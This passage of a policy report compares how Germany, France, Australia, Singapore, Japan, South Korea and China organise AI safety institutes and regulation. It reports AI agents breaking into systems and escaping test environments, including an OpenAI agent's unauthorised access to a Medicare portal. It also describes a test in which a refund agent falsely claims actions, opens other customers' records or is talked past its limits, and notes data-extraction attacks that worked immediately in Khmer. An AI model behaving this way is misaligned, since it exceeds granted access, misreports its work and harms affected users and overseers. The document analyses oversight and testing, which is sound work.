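For models on the European market, the law solves much of the access problem. A company can't simply ignore the Office's request for a model, as it might ignore one from an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation. The British institute's early access to Mythos doesn't disprove this, because Anthropic granted it in April, four months before the Commission could compel companies to provide access. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's technology department.

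The Act leaves room for doubt about whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can, but the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market (*Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). The Act's duties apply once a model reaches the market, which may be months after its developer began using it internally.

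After the summer's incidents, Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. A Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

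Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The text of the rules partly supports her. Developers of systemic-risk models have to assess risks that arise from development as well as use, and the power to keep a model off the market would make little sense if the Commission always had to wait for its release. Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

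These arguments justify punishing a failure better than they justify requiring a routine early test. If the official's statement reflects the Commission's position, the Office could investigate an escape but would need the developer's consent to examine a model that stayed in the laboratory. As with a British law, a company could also keep its model off the European market, and criminals elsewhere could still use it against Europeans.

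The law doesn't guarantee full cooperation either. Developers already have to report serious incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Yet according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission can't obtain records that a company never kept, even if the threat of a fine can discourage the company from hiding what it knows.

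Using the powers against American companies is also politically risky. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target them, and Bloomberg expected formal proceedings to increase the tension. The Commission might therefore hesitate to restrict a popular American model, even with good evidence.

In a debate in May 2026, some members of the European Parliament said that EU rules were inadequate for the security risks of models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Supporters of the Act think the shortage of capacity is a bigger problem than the law's wording. In November, The Future Society, two other non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to defend it. They wanted the Commission to use every enforcement step, from evaluations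 to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used.

Their reply is persuasive about released models, which the Commission already has the right to examine, though it mainly lacks the people and facilities to do so. For unreleased models, the law may help indirectly. A developer that expects a compulsory evaluation after release has some reason to show the model to the Office earlier and fix any problems before launch. But early testing helps the developer only if the Office's testers are good enough to find the problems.

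## Legal form and powers in Germany, France and Australia

The European AI Office supervises models on the EU market, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for Germany to have its own institute. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union market, so a danger that mainly threatens one country might get little attention at EU level.

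Germany, France and Australia founded their institutes after Britain did, and none of them copied the British model. Germany began with the staff of two agencies and has not decided what form the permanent institute will take. France linked four existing bodies without creating a legal entity. Australia put a small advisory institute inside a ministry and a year later announced a separate regulator with the power to impose penalties.

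### Germany's virtual start

Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute, more than two years after Germany endorsed the Seoul statement. One likely reason for the timing was Anthropic's Mythos model, which the German government could not access at first, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted world-class experts who could test such models quickly and advise the government.

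Germany's institute, now called AISI Deutschland, started as a "virtual" body that uses the people and structures of two existing agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is the cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which is the central authority for enforcing the AI Act in Germany. A ministry spokesperson said in early August that a core group from the two agencies was already working, and the government announced on 31 August that the institute had opened in Berlin. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

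BSI covers "security", the protection of AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. BNetzA covers "safety", which dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrates with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that overlooks a tumour. This division doesn't work well for frontier models. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents were safety failures, because nobody had intended them, but they were also cyberattacks. Either agency could therefore claim such a case or leave it to the other.

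The virtual start saved time. Germany opened the institute 12 weeks after deciding to create it, without a founding law or a new building. But borrowing officials from BSI and BNetzA doesn't give the country more people who can test a frontier model.

### What the German institute should cover

Pralle and colleagues consider the institute's scope the most important open question. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity. The ministry wants the institute to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and to share security findings with businesses and civil society. This work would all be useful, but the same few experts would have to do it.

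The digital industry association Bitkom wants a much narrower institute. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes that the institute study only how frontier models affect national security and sovereignty, particularly through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Other bodies would continue to deal with employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. Bitkom also wants the institute to have no regulatory role. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that can't punish them. But the idea does not come only from industry. According to Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), KIRA, a non-profit centre that studies AI risks, had already asked for an independent scientific institute instead of a regulator in March 2025.

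Which models the institute should cover is also unsettled. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised models that might fall outside the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, such as genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They acknowledge that a very broad definition could give the institute too much to do.

The government has said that the institute will not regulate, and BSI has confirmed this. But both founding agencies have enforcement powers. A developer might fear that BNetzA would use information shared with the institute in confidence to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing confidential about a particular developer. That would be hard to guarantee while the agencies' own staff do the institute's work, because they can't forget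 what they learned in a test. A permanent institute with its own employees could keep confidential information from the agencies much more easily.

The fear matters most for unreleased models, since the Commission can demand information about released ones anyway.

### The case for a state-owned company

Pralle and colleagues favour making the permanent institute a GmbH (limited liability company) owned solely by the federal government. Bitkom wants the same. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is a company of this kind and has had its own law since 2023.

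An ordinary federal authority has to follow the public sector's collective pay agreements. A GmbH is not bound by them in the same way, but if it receives federal funding, another rule prohibits it from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND law lets the company make its own exceptions when it has compelling reasons, so that it can quickly hire someone who has other offers. The German institute would need a similar exemption. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise cited by Pralle and colleagues.

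Annual budgets also suit the work poorly, because a new model can change an institute's priorities within weeks. Under German budget law, parliament can let a body carry money into later years and move it between approved purposes. SPRIND can do this with 30% of its annual federal funding. If the institute had the €75 million a year that Bitkom wants, the same rule would cover €22.5 million.

A GmbH would not be independent of ministers. As its sole owner, the government would appoint the executive director and could give the company instructions and demand information from it. Pralle and colleagues consider these controls a way to keep the company democratically accountable. The same controls could also let a minister delay an embarrassing finding, unless the founding law or the company's articles prevented it.

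The main weakness in the case for a GmbH is that most of the benefits come from special legislation, as Pralle and colleagues accept. They leave open whether parliament could give a public authority the same freedoms. German law already lets some non-university research institutions carry money over in a similar way. If parliament has to pass a law either way, the choice between a company and an authority may matter less than the law's rules on pay, money and publication.

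Bitkom wants the cabinet to create the company quickly and parliament to pass a law later that would provide the pay exemption and, in the medium term, access to classified material. But Bitkom also says that the institute's success depends above all on hiring an internationally respected technical head and a strong founding team. Under its plan, the company might have to recruit these people before it could pay them enough or show them classified material. Passing the law first would be slower but would give the institute a better chance of hiring them.

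Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year afterwards. Other proposals start at €60 million a year, and Pralle and colleagues put the British institute's annual funding at £66 million. Bitkom proposes releasing the money in stages as the institute hires top specialists. This would protect taxpayers from funding an institute that can't find qualified staff, but candidates may hesitate to join before the money for computers and colleagues is secure.

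In July 2026 the German government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. The legal form was still undecided after the Berlin opening, so the GmbH remains a proposal.

### Berlin or Saarbrücken

The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to put the institute near the ministries. Saarland had campaigned for Saarbrücken and offered to cover the rent for a time. Saarbrücken has a university, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the CISPA cybersecurity centre, two Max Planck Institutes and branches of both founding agencies. Bavaria wanted the institute in Munich, and individual members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. The location for the second phase is still undecided.

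Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for that phase as well. The institute will have to advise several ministries at short notice, sometimes using classified material, and they expect recruitment to be easier in the capital. Saarland's argument is partly about regional policy, since Germany traditionally spreads federal institutions around the country and Saarland wants to become a technology centre. That aim is legitimate but has little to do with how well the institute would work.

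The advisers have more reason to be in Berlin than the engineers, who could run most tests from anywhere with a secure connection. A second site in Saarbrücken could therefore work once the institute is large enough, but splitting a team of a few dozen people between two cities would probably do more harm than good.

### France's federation of existing bodies

France made permanent what Germany treats as a first phase. On 31 January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It coordinates four public bodies:

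- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing;
- PEReN, a group of government specialists who analyse digital platforms and their algorithms.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ people or sign contracts in its own name.

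The four members already had complementary skills, including ANSSI's knowledge of how attackers break into networks and LNE's experience in making measurements that other laboratories can repeat. Inria and LNE had also started an AI evaluation centre in July 2024, whose tasks the Centre for Future Generations described as developing new tests, providing the equipment to run them and organising regular evaluation campaigns. France could therefore begin work without passing a law or recruiting a whole staff. By July 2026 the French institute was leading work on one of the Network's open questions about evaluation, so it evidently doesn't need its own legal form to contribute abroad.

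The federation might also make access to models easier than the German arrangement does. Inria and LNE are research and testing bodies, so a developer could share a model with them without handing it directly to a regulator.

The disadvantages are likely to appear when the members' priorities conflict. If ANSSI needs its best people to deal with a serious cyberattack, it will probably take them off a model evaluation, and INESIA has no employees to replace them. France also has no new employer that parliament could exempt from the usual pay rules. A company that wants to share an unreleased model has to agree with one or more of the members on who will store it and who may see the results. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much France spends on this work. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed the evaluation centre's funding as unclear.

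The Centre generally thought that new institutes can be faster and more flexible, while existing bodies already have expertise and established procedures. Its evidence was from 2024, when most institutes had barely started. Germany's experience since then suggests that borrowing from existing bodies can be quicker at first. A new body has the advantage later, when it needs to hire many specialists of a kind that no agency already employs.

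### Australia's advisory institute

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action against risks. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in July 2026 that the institute had become fully operational earlier that year.

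IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that Australia's institute received A$30 million and no statutory powers. Even if the institute spent it all in one year, it would have much less than any of the amounts that Germans have proposed. It was to monitor harms and give advice, while existing regulators would continue to enforce general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection. The government had previously proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI but dropped them.

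Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed this approach, because AI has many uses and the government would look for gaps in the law before filling them. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared it to trying to "regulate drones with road rules". She argued that laws written for people and ordinary software don't anticipate AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

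ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a memorandum under which Britain's institute and Australia's new one will do joint research, share what they learn about AI capabilities, develop good testing practice and exchange staff. A few months beside an experienced British team may help a small institute more than the published guidance, which leaves out much of what testers learn from their mistakes. The agreement does not appear to give Australia access to unreleased models.

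### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It reached non-public data but no sensitive personal information. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

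Until then the government had opposed a single AI regulator. MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) reported that Charlton argued in May that AI would be part of "every single part of our economy". In July he was still promising to work through every relevant agency. That month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department to draft national standards, with legislation due in early 2027. But Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* shows that his plans largely concerned the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian artists and writers whose work AI companies use.

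On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers announced that these standards would include compulsory safety rules for frontier AI companies, enforced by a new regulator. At the press conference, Albanese called the Medicare incident "completely unacceptable" and said "it can't be allowed to happen again". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that he described the incident's direct effects as minor but warned that the next one might be more serious.

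This was a smaller reversal than it seems. Charlton's argument is convincing against a single regulator for every hospital, bank and shop that uses AI, but much less so against the regulator the government now proposes, which would cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models.

### What the Australian regulator would do

*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, sets out the proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls from development to deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and adapt when the standards change. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not said how large these would be, when the duties would start or which models they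 would cover. It describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge", and companies will need a threshold to know whether the law applies to them.

Rapid reporting would have fixed only part of what went wrong with the Medicare portal. OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days to report the breach after discovering it, depending on when in August it found out, and a deadline could have cut that to days or hours. But for most of the 12 weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring inside the company or on the portal could have shortened that period. The proposed security controls could require better internal monitoring if the government writes them precisely enough.

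The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to companies operating in Australia. An agent that escapes from a test in another country can reach an Australian website even if its developer doesn't operate in Australia. Australia would still depend on foreign governments to regulate such developers.

It isn't entirely clear who would do the independent evaluations. Information Age reported that the AI Safety Institute would, while White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes them as third-party evaluations. If the institute does them, it will move from advising to testing every frontier model whose developer operates in Australia, and A$30 million is unlikely to be enough. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers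 were in the plan and wants the government to set minimum requirements for their abilities.

Australia's institute would stay separate from the regulator, so it could remain a research body, as Britain's could under a law that only compelled companies to give access. But the two bodies are supposed to work together, so a company will assume that whatever it tells the institute may reach the regulator. Compulsory access makes this worry less damaging than the similar one about BNetzA in Germany.

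On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident, all of which it has accepted. Two of them could conflict. One is to consider criminal law reform, including an offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The other is to explore legal protection for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible, since its report could become evidence against it. Piper Alderman noted that the announcement of the new duties included no limits on how the government could use these reports.

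The government has kept the full review secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outside experts therefore can't check whether the recommendations address the causes of the breach.

The table separates what exists from what governments have announced or others have proposed. The French entries date from 2024 and 2025, and the German and Australian entries date from the second half of 2026 unless otherwise stated.

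| | Germany | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Exists: virtual institute based on two agencies. Proposed: state-owned GmbH | Exists: federation of four bodies without a legal entity | Exists: institute within a ministry. Announced: separate regulator |
| Parent body | Digital and interior ministries | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
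| Budget | Proposed: €60 million to at least €75 million a year | Unclear (evaluation centre, 2024) | A$30 million for the institute (2025) |
| Powers | Exists: research and advice, no regulatory mandate | Exists: evaluation and coordination, no new legal powers | Exists: advice only. Announced: compulsory evaluations and incident reports, with penalties through the regulator |
| First work | By early August 2026 | July 2024 (evaluation centre); INESIA announced January 2025 | Fully operational in the first half of 2026 |

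## Specialised testing in Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Britain's institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, but the institutes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea did not, and had to find other ways to be useful. Singapore's institute specialises in testing finished products, such as AI customer service agents. Japan's institute writes guides and coordinates a dozen ministries and agencies. South Korea's institute tests Korean and foreign models, partly with its own Korean-language questions.

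### Singapore: testing the product, not just the model

In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology industry, does much of the practical work with businesses.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute mainly argues that people use AI systems, not bare models. A system is the whole product a company builds around a model, including its documents, filters, memory and tools. The institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates how the dangers change. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, but a customer service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. A model's high score on a public test doesn't rule out any of these errors.

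The institute adapted its method from IMDA's guide to testing applications. The example below follows its steps, but the shop and all the numbers are invented.

An online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers, look up their orders and pay refunds of up to S$100. Testers first list what the agent can do, how each action could go wrong and what would happen if the existing protections failed. The agent might pay the wrong amount, misstate the shop's policy, claim to have paid when it hasn't, open another customer's records or exceed the refund limit because someone persuaded it to. The testers plan more tests for the most damaging failures.

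Next, the testers build a realistic environment. They reach the agent through the interface a customer would use, with the same filters and memory of earlier conversations. The agent works with a copy of the order database and a payment tool that sends the usual messages but moves no money. The testers sometimes make the tool fail, to reflect failures in real tools.

The testers then write 200 test conversations. They start from real customer messages, remove personal details and use AI to create variations, which experienced complaints staff check for realism. The conversations cover every type of refund and include vague requests, angry customers and fraudsters. The testers run 20 first to find mistakes in the test before paying for the rest.

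The measures cover both the outcome (whether the right customer got the right amount) and the agent's process. If the shop requires fixed steps, testers can check that the agent followed them in order. That check would wrongly fail a good solution when the agent may choose its own route, so testers then look for milestones, such as confirming the purchase before paying the customer.

Marking combines fixed rules, AI graders and people. Rules are reliable for anything with a definite answer, such as an amount of money. AI graders can judge free text, but the institute warns that they may give different marks on different runs or have the same biases as the system they grade. People are the most reliable graders, but they are too slow to read everything.

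| Failure | How testers detect it | Conversations affected, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund decision or amount | A rule compares the database with the correct answer | 20 |
| Agent claims an action it did not take | An AI grader finds the claim and a rule checks the log | 9 |
| Agent opens another customer's records | A rule searches the log | 12 |
| Agent misstates the refund policy | An AI grader applies written criteria and people check a sample | 7 |
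| Agent exceeds the S$100 limit | A rule checks every payment | 0 |

The agent reached the right outcome in 180 conversations, or 90%. But in 18 of those it also did something else wrong, which a test of outcomes alone would have missed, so it was fully correct and safe in only 162, or 81%.

The institute offers no universal pass mark. It suggests treating some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score, and comparing the rest with an earlier version or with human staff. However, a test can miss rare unacceptable failures, as the last row of the table illustrates. An agent that exceeded the limit in 1.5% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of showing no such failure in 200 independent conversations, yet it would make about 150 excessive payments in 10,000. The shop should therefore also make its payment software reject anything above S$100, whatever the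 agent requests.

Most of these steps are familiar from software testing, but AI applications behave less consistently than ordinary software. In a challenge where people tried to extract data from AI applications, IMDA found that an application might protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on another. One participant needed more than an hour to extract data in English but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer. A single participant's result doesn't show how large the gap usually is, but it is relevant to companies with Khmer-speaking customers.

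The method's greatest weakness is that results from different products are hard to compare, as the institute acknowledges. An 81% score for a refund agent is barely comparable to an 81% score for a hospital assistant. The method's practical advantage is that the company using the product can give testers access, so they don't have to wait for an American developer to share an unreleased model.

Companies have taken part in this kind of testing. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from IMDA's subsidiary AI Verify Foundation, describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a separate project with IMDA in which a private firm tested Singapore Airlines' search assistant.

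GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (May 2026) reported that the foundation would start accrediting testing firms later that year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want something similar for Britain. If the accredited firms use the institute's method, the institute could shape many more tests than its own staff could run.

### Japan: guides and coordination

The secretariat of Japan's institute is part of the IPA, a public technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A July presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists five technical organisations and 12 participating ministries and agencies, including those for defence, health and transport. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute, while a committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, assesses its projects. Murakami is also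 group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's mandate is to support the government with research and evaluation methods, bring together Japanese companies and researchers, and work towards agreement with other countries. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, some part-time, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report puts the British institute's staff at about 200.

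Coordination is useful for subjects that no single ministry controls. A care robot might concern the health ministry, the economy ministry and the police. More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard).

The arrangement also slows the institute down. In its own report, the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information, and acknowledges that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment harder. Germany could have similar problems if its virtual first phase lasts.

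The institute is best known for two guides. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* sets out what a company should examine in its AI system, and the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to attack the system. The institute revised both in March 2025, adding examples for systems that handle more than one type of data, such as text and images, and detailed attack procedures based on a trial with a prototype.

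Many companies found it hard to turn this advice into tests, because preparing the specific questions and data they needed took expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data. Companies can use it unchanged or adapt it to their own products. About ten companies joined a task force to discuss improvements, and about 100 people attended its public meeting in February 2026.

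In a summary of the task force's work, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) warned against AI that is "safe but inconvenient" as well as AI that is unsafe. This concern is sensible for a product test, since the refund agent could avoid every wrong payment by refusing all refunds. It matters much less for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

The institute has also tried to make Japanese and American guidance easier to use together. In 2024 Japan and the United States compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, starting with their terminology. This kind of comparison is called a crosswalk, and it shows a company that follows one document what it would still have to do under the other. The institute has since worked on a standard procedure for crosswalks. Crosswalks save companies work, but testers can still measure "robustness", for example,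 differently even when two documents agree on the word.

Japan plans to go beyond guides and coordination. In October 2025 its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, and it now plans its own facilities for testing how people might misuse frontier models. In December the government decided to roughly double the institute's staff. Figures from a South Korean lawmaker's office, published in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), suggest a long-term target of about 200 staff and put Japan's related budget at more than 80 billion won (about $60 million) after a supplementary budget.

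Japan's AI law allows the government to investigate AI providers and give them guidance, but these powers are weak. On 27 November a government panel outlined amendments that would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The institute already planned to give technical support to investigations under the existing law.

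### South Korea: a small institute in a national laboratory

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 as an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a national laboratory under the science ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described plans for policy, evaluation and technology divisions. ETRI provided the institute's first staff and led five years of work on an international specification for testing AI systems.

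The South Korean institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won, or nearly $7 million. By September its evaluation office had seven people, six of whom tested models and one of whom worked on law and standards. They had five servers with AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker whose office published the figures, wants the institute to have more independence, so he had reason to emphasise its weakness. His comparisons with other countries are also rough. His office listed 34 staff at the American centre, while the Japanese institute had given a figure of about 60 in March.

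The Korean institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, an average of one every 12 days. Britain's institute took five months to build a single hard cyber range, so most of the Korean evaluations must have been much simpler or relied on existing tests.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge them. In May 2026 the institute published the names of the 42 models and what it had tested, but no detailed results. The main exception was Kanana, a model by the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute tested with the country's Telecommunications Technology Association. In June the institute released its first report with detailed figures, from a test of AI agents that it had run with Singapore. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reported that people in the industry thought the institute had earlier withheld results because it was reluctant to reveal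 how far Korean models were behind American ones.

The theory is plausible because the science ministry, which oversees ETRI, also runs the competition to build national AI models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing. The original goal was a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The government also plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on a separate frontier AI programme from March 2027. That is more than 500 times the institute's 2026 budget, though the programme may last several years.

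The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company concerned refuses. This exception weakens the promise considerably, because companies with bad results are the most likely to refuse.

Although small, the institute offers foreign developers expertise in Korean-language testing that they can't easily get from the British or American institutes. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with OpenAI to share testing methods and apply the institute's Korean-language questions to OpenAI's models. The science ministry made agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and the one with Anthropic includes testing models' safety in Korean.

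### What the AI Basic Act asks of the Korean institute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). It combines support for the AI industry with rules on safety and transparency. Article 12 provides for an AI safety institute, and Article 32 covers the duty to ensure that AI is safe (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the institute's task as research and analysis of safety risks, along with cooperation.

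The Act gives the institute a firmer legal basis than an ordinary ministerial decision would, but doesn't make it independent. Lee wants parliament to amend the Act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments. Other lawmakers introduced nine amendments with different aims between late June and early August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Six people could hardly do all the testing that such a system would require.

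On 6 November the presidential AI strategy council decided that the government should generally amend existing laws rather than write new ones. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reported an exception for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover. The institute already tests models for dangers to national security, so lawmakers may have to decide which law should govern those tests.

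### Too small, or too close to industry?

The objection that these institutes are too small is strongest for frontier testing. Six Korean evaluators can't do what more than 100 technical specialists do in Britain, and five servers are too few to run the largest open models properly. Kim considers Britain the leader in evaluation and wants to catch up. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reports that he has also discussed the possibility of a third country testing American and Chinese models if the two governments can't inspect each other's. That would require many more testers, and China might not consider an American ally neutral.

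Size matters less for the other work, because a few good specialists can write a method that hundreds of companies use, and testing an AI agent that handles refunds doesn't take a supercomputer. The three institutes also have some influence beyond their own staff. Singapore led the Network's tests of whether agents leak data or assist fraud, and a Japanese government committee on AI security used the Japanese institute's list of known attacks as reference material. These examples show that others take the work seriously, but counts of participants and documents don't measure how many companies fixed or withheld a product because of a test.

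Closeness to industrial policy is a more serious problem, although it has advantages. Singapore's access to real products depends on good relations with business. Japan's Cabinet Office funds guides, tools and benchmarks through a programme whose stated aim is to increase private investment in AI. Better testing could well do that, since companies are more likely to buy products they trust. But an institute with this aim has some incentive to choose tests that most products will pass.

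In South Korea the conflict is more direct, because the same ministry supports the developers and oversees the testers. Ending the companies' right to block publication, at least for models that receive public funding, would help more than extra money, which wouldn't solve the conflict alone. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in the national competition in February 2027. If the institute published detailed safety results for both, including the bad ones, outsiders would have good reason to trust its judgement of other Korean models.

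## Networks of existing bodies in China and India

China and India have far more AI researchers than Singapore or South Korea. Both countries linked universities, laboratories and official bodies that already worked on AI safety, rather than gathering their researchers in a single testing institute. Neither country was a member of the Network in July 2026.

### An association that represents China abroad

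China signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit but had no counterpart to the new institutes for more than a year. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as a way for China to join international discussions after its exclusion from the Network.

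CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which describes the body better than "association" does. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The think tank IAPS had already searched open sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. In a note added to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* in August 2025, IAPS observed that most of CnAISDA's members were among the institutions it had found.

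CnAISDA's relation to the state is less clear than that of an institute inside a ministry. It says it represents China, and according to DigiChina the government apparently put it forward. But in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit prominent thinkers with building it and expect it to face substantial challenges at home. The LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, found that many actors compete over Chinese AI policy despite the national government's influence. A foreign institute therefore couldn't assume that Chinese ministries would honour an understanding it reached with CnAISDA.

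CnAISDA may not keep its role abroad either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation, which it calls WAIO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance and represent China and its allies at the United Nations. Such an organisation could negotiate for China, but it would be an unusual choice for testing Chinese models.

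### Technical capacity at home

Most of China's visible testing capacity belongs to CnAISDA's members. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the broadest set of tests, which examined Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and self-replication.

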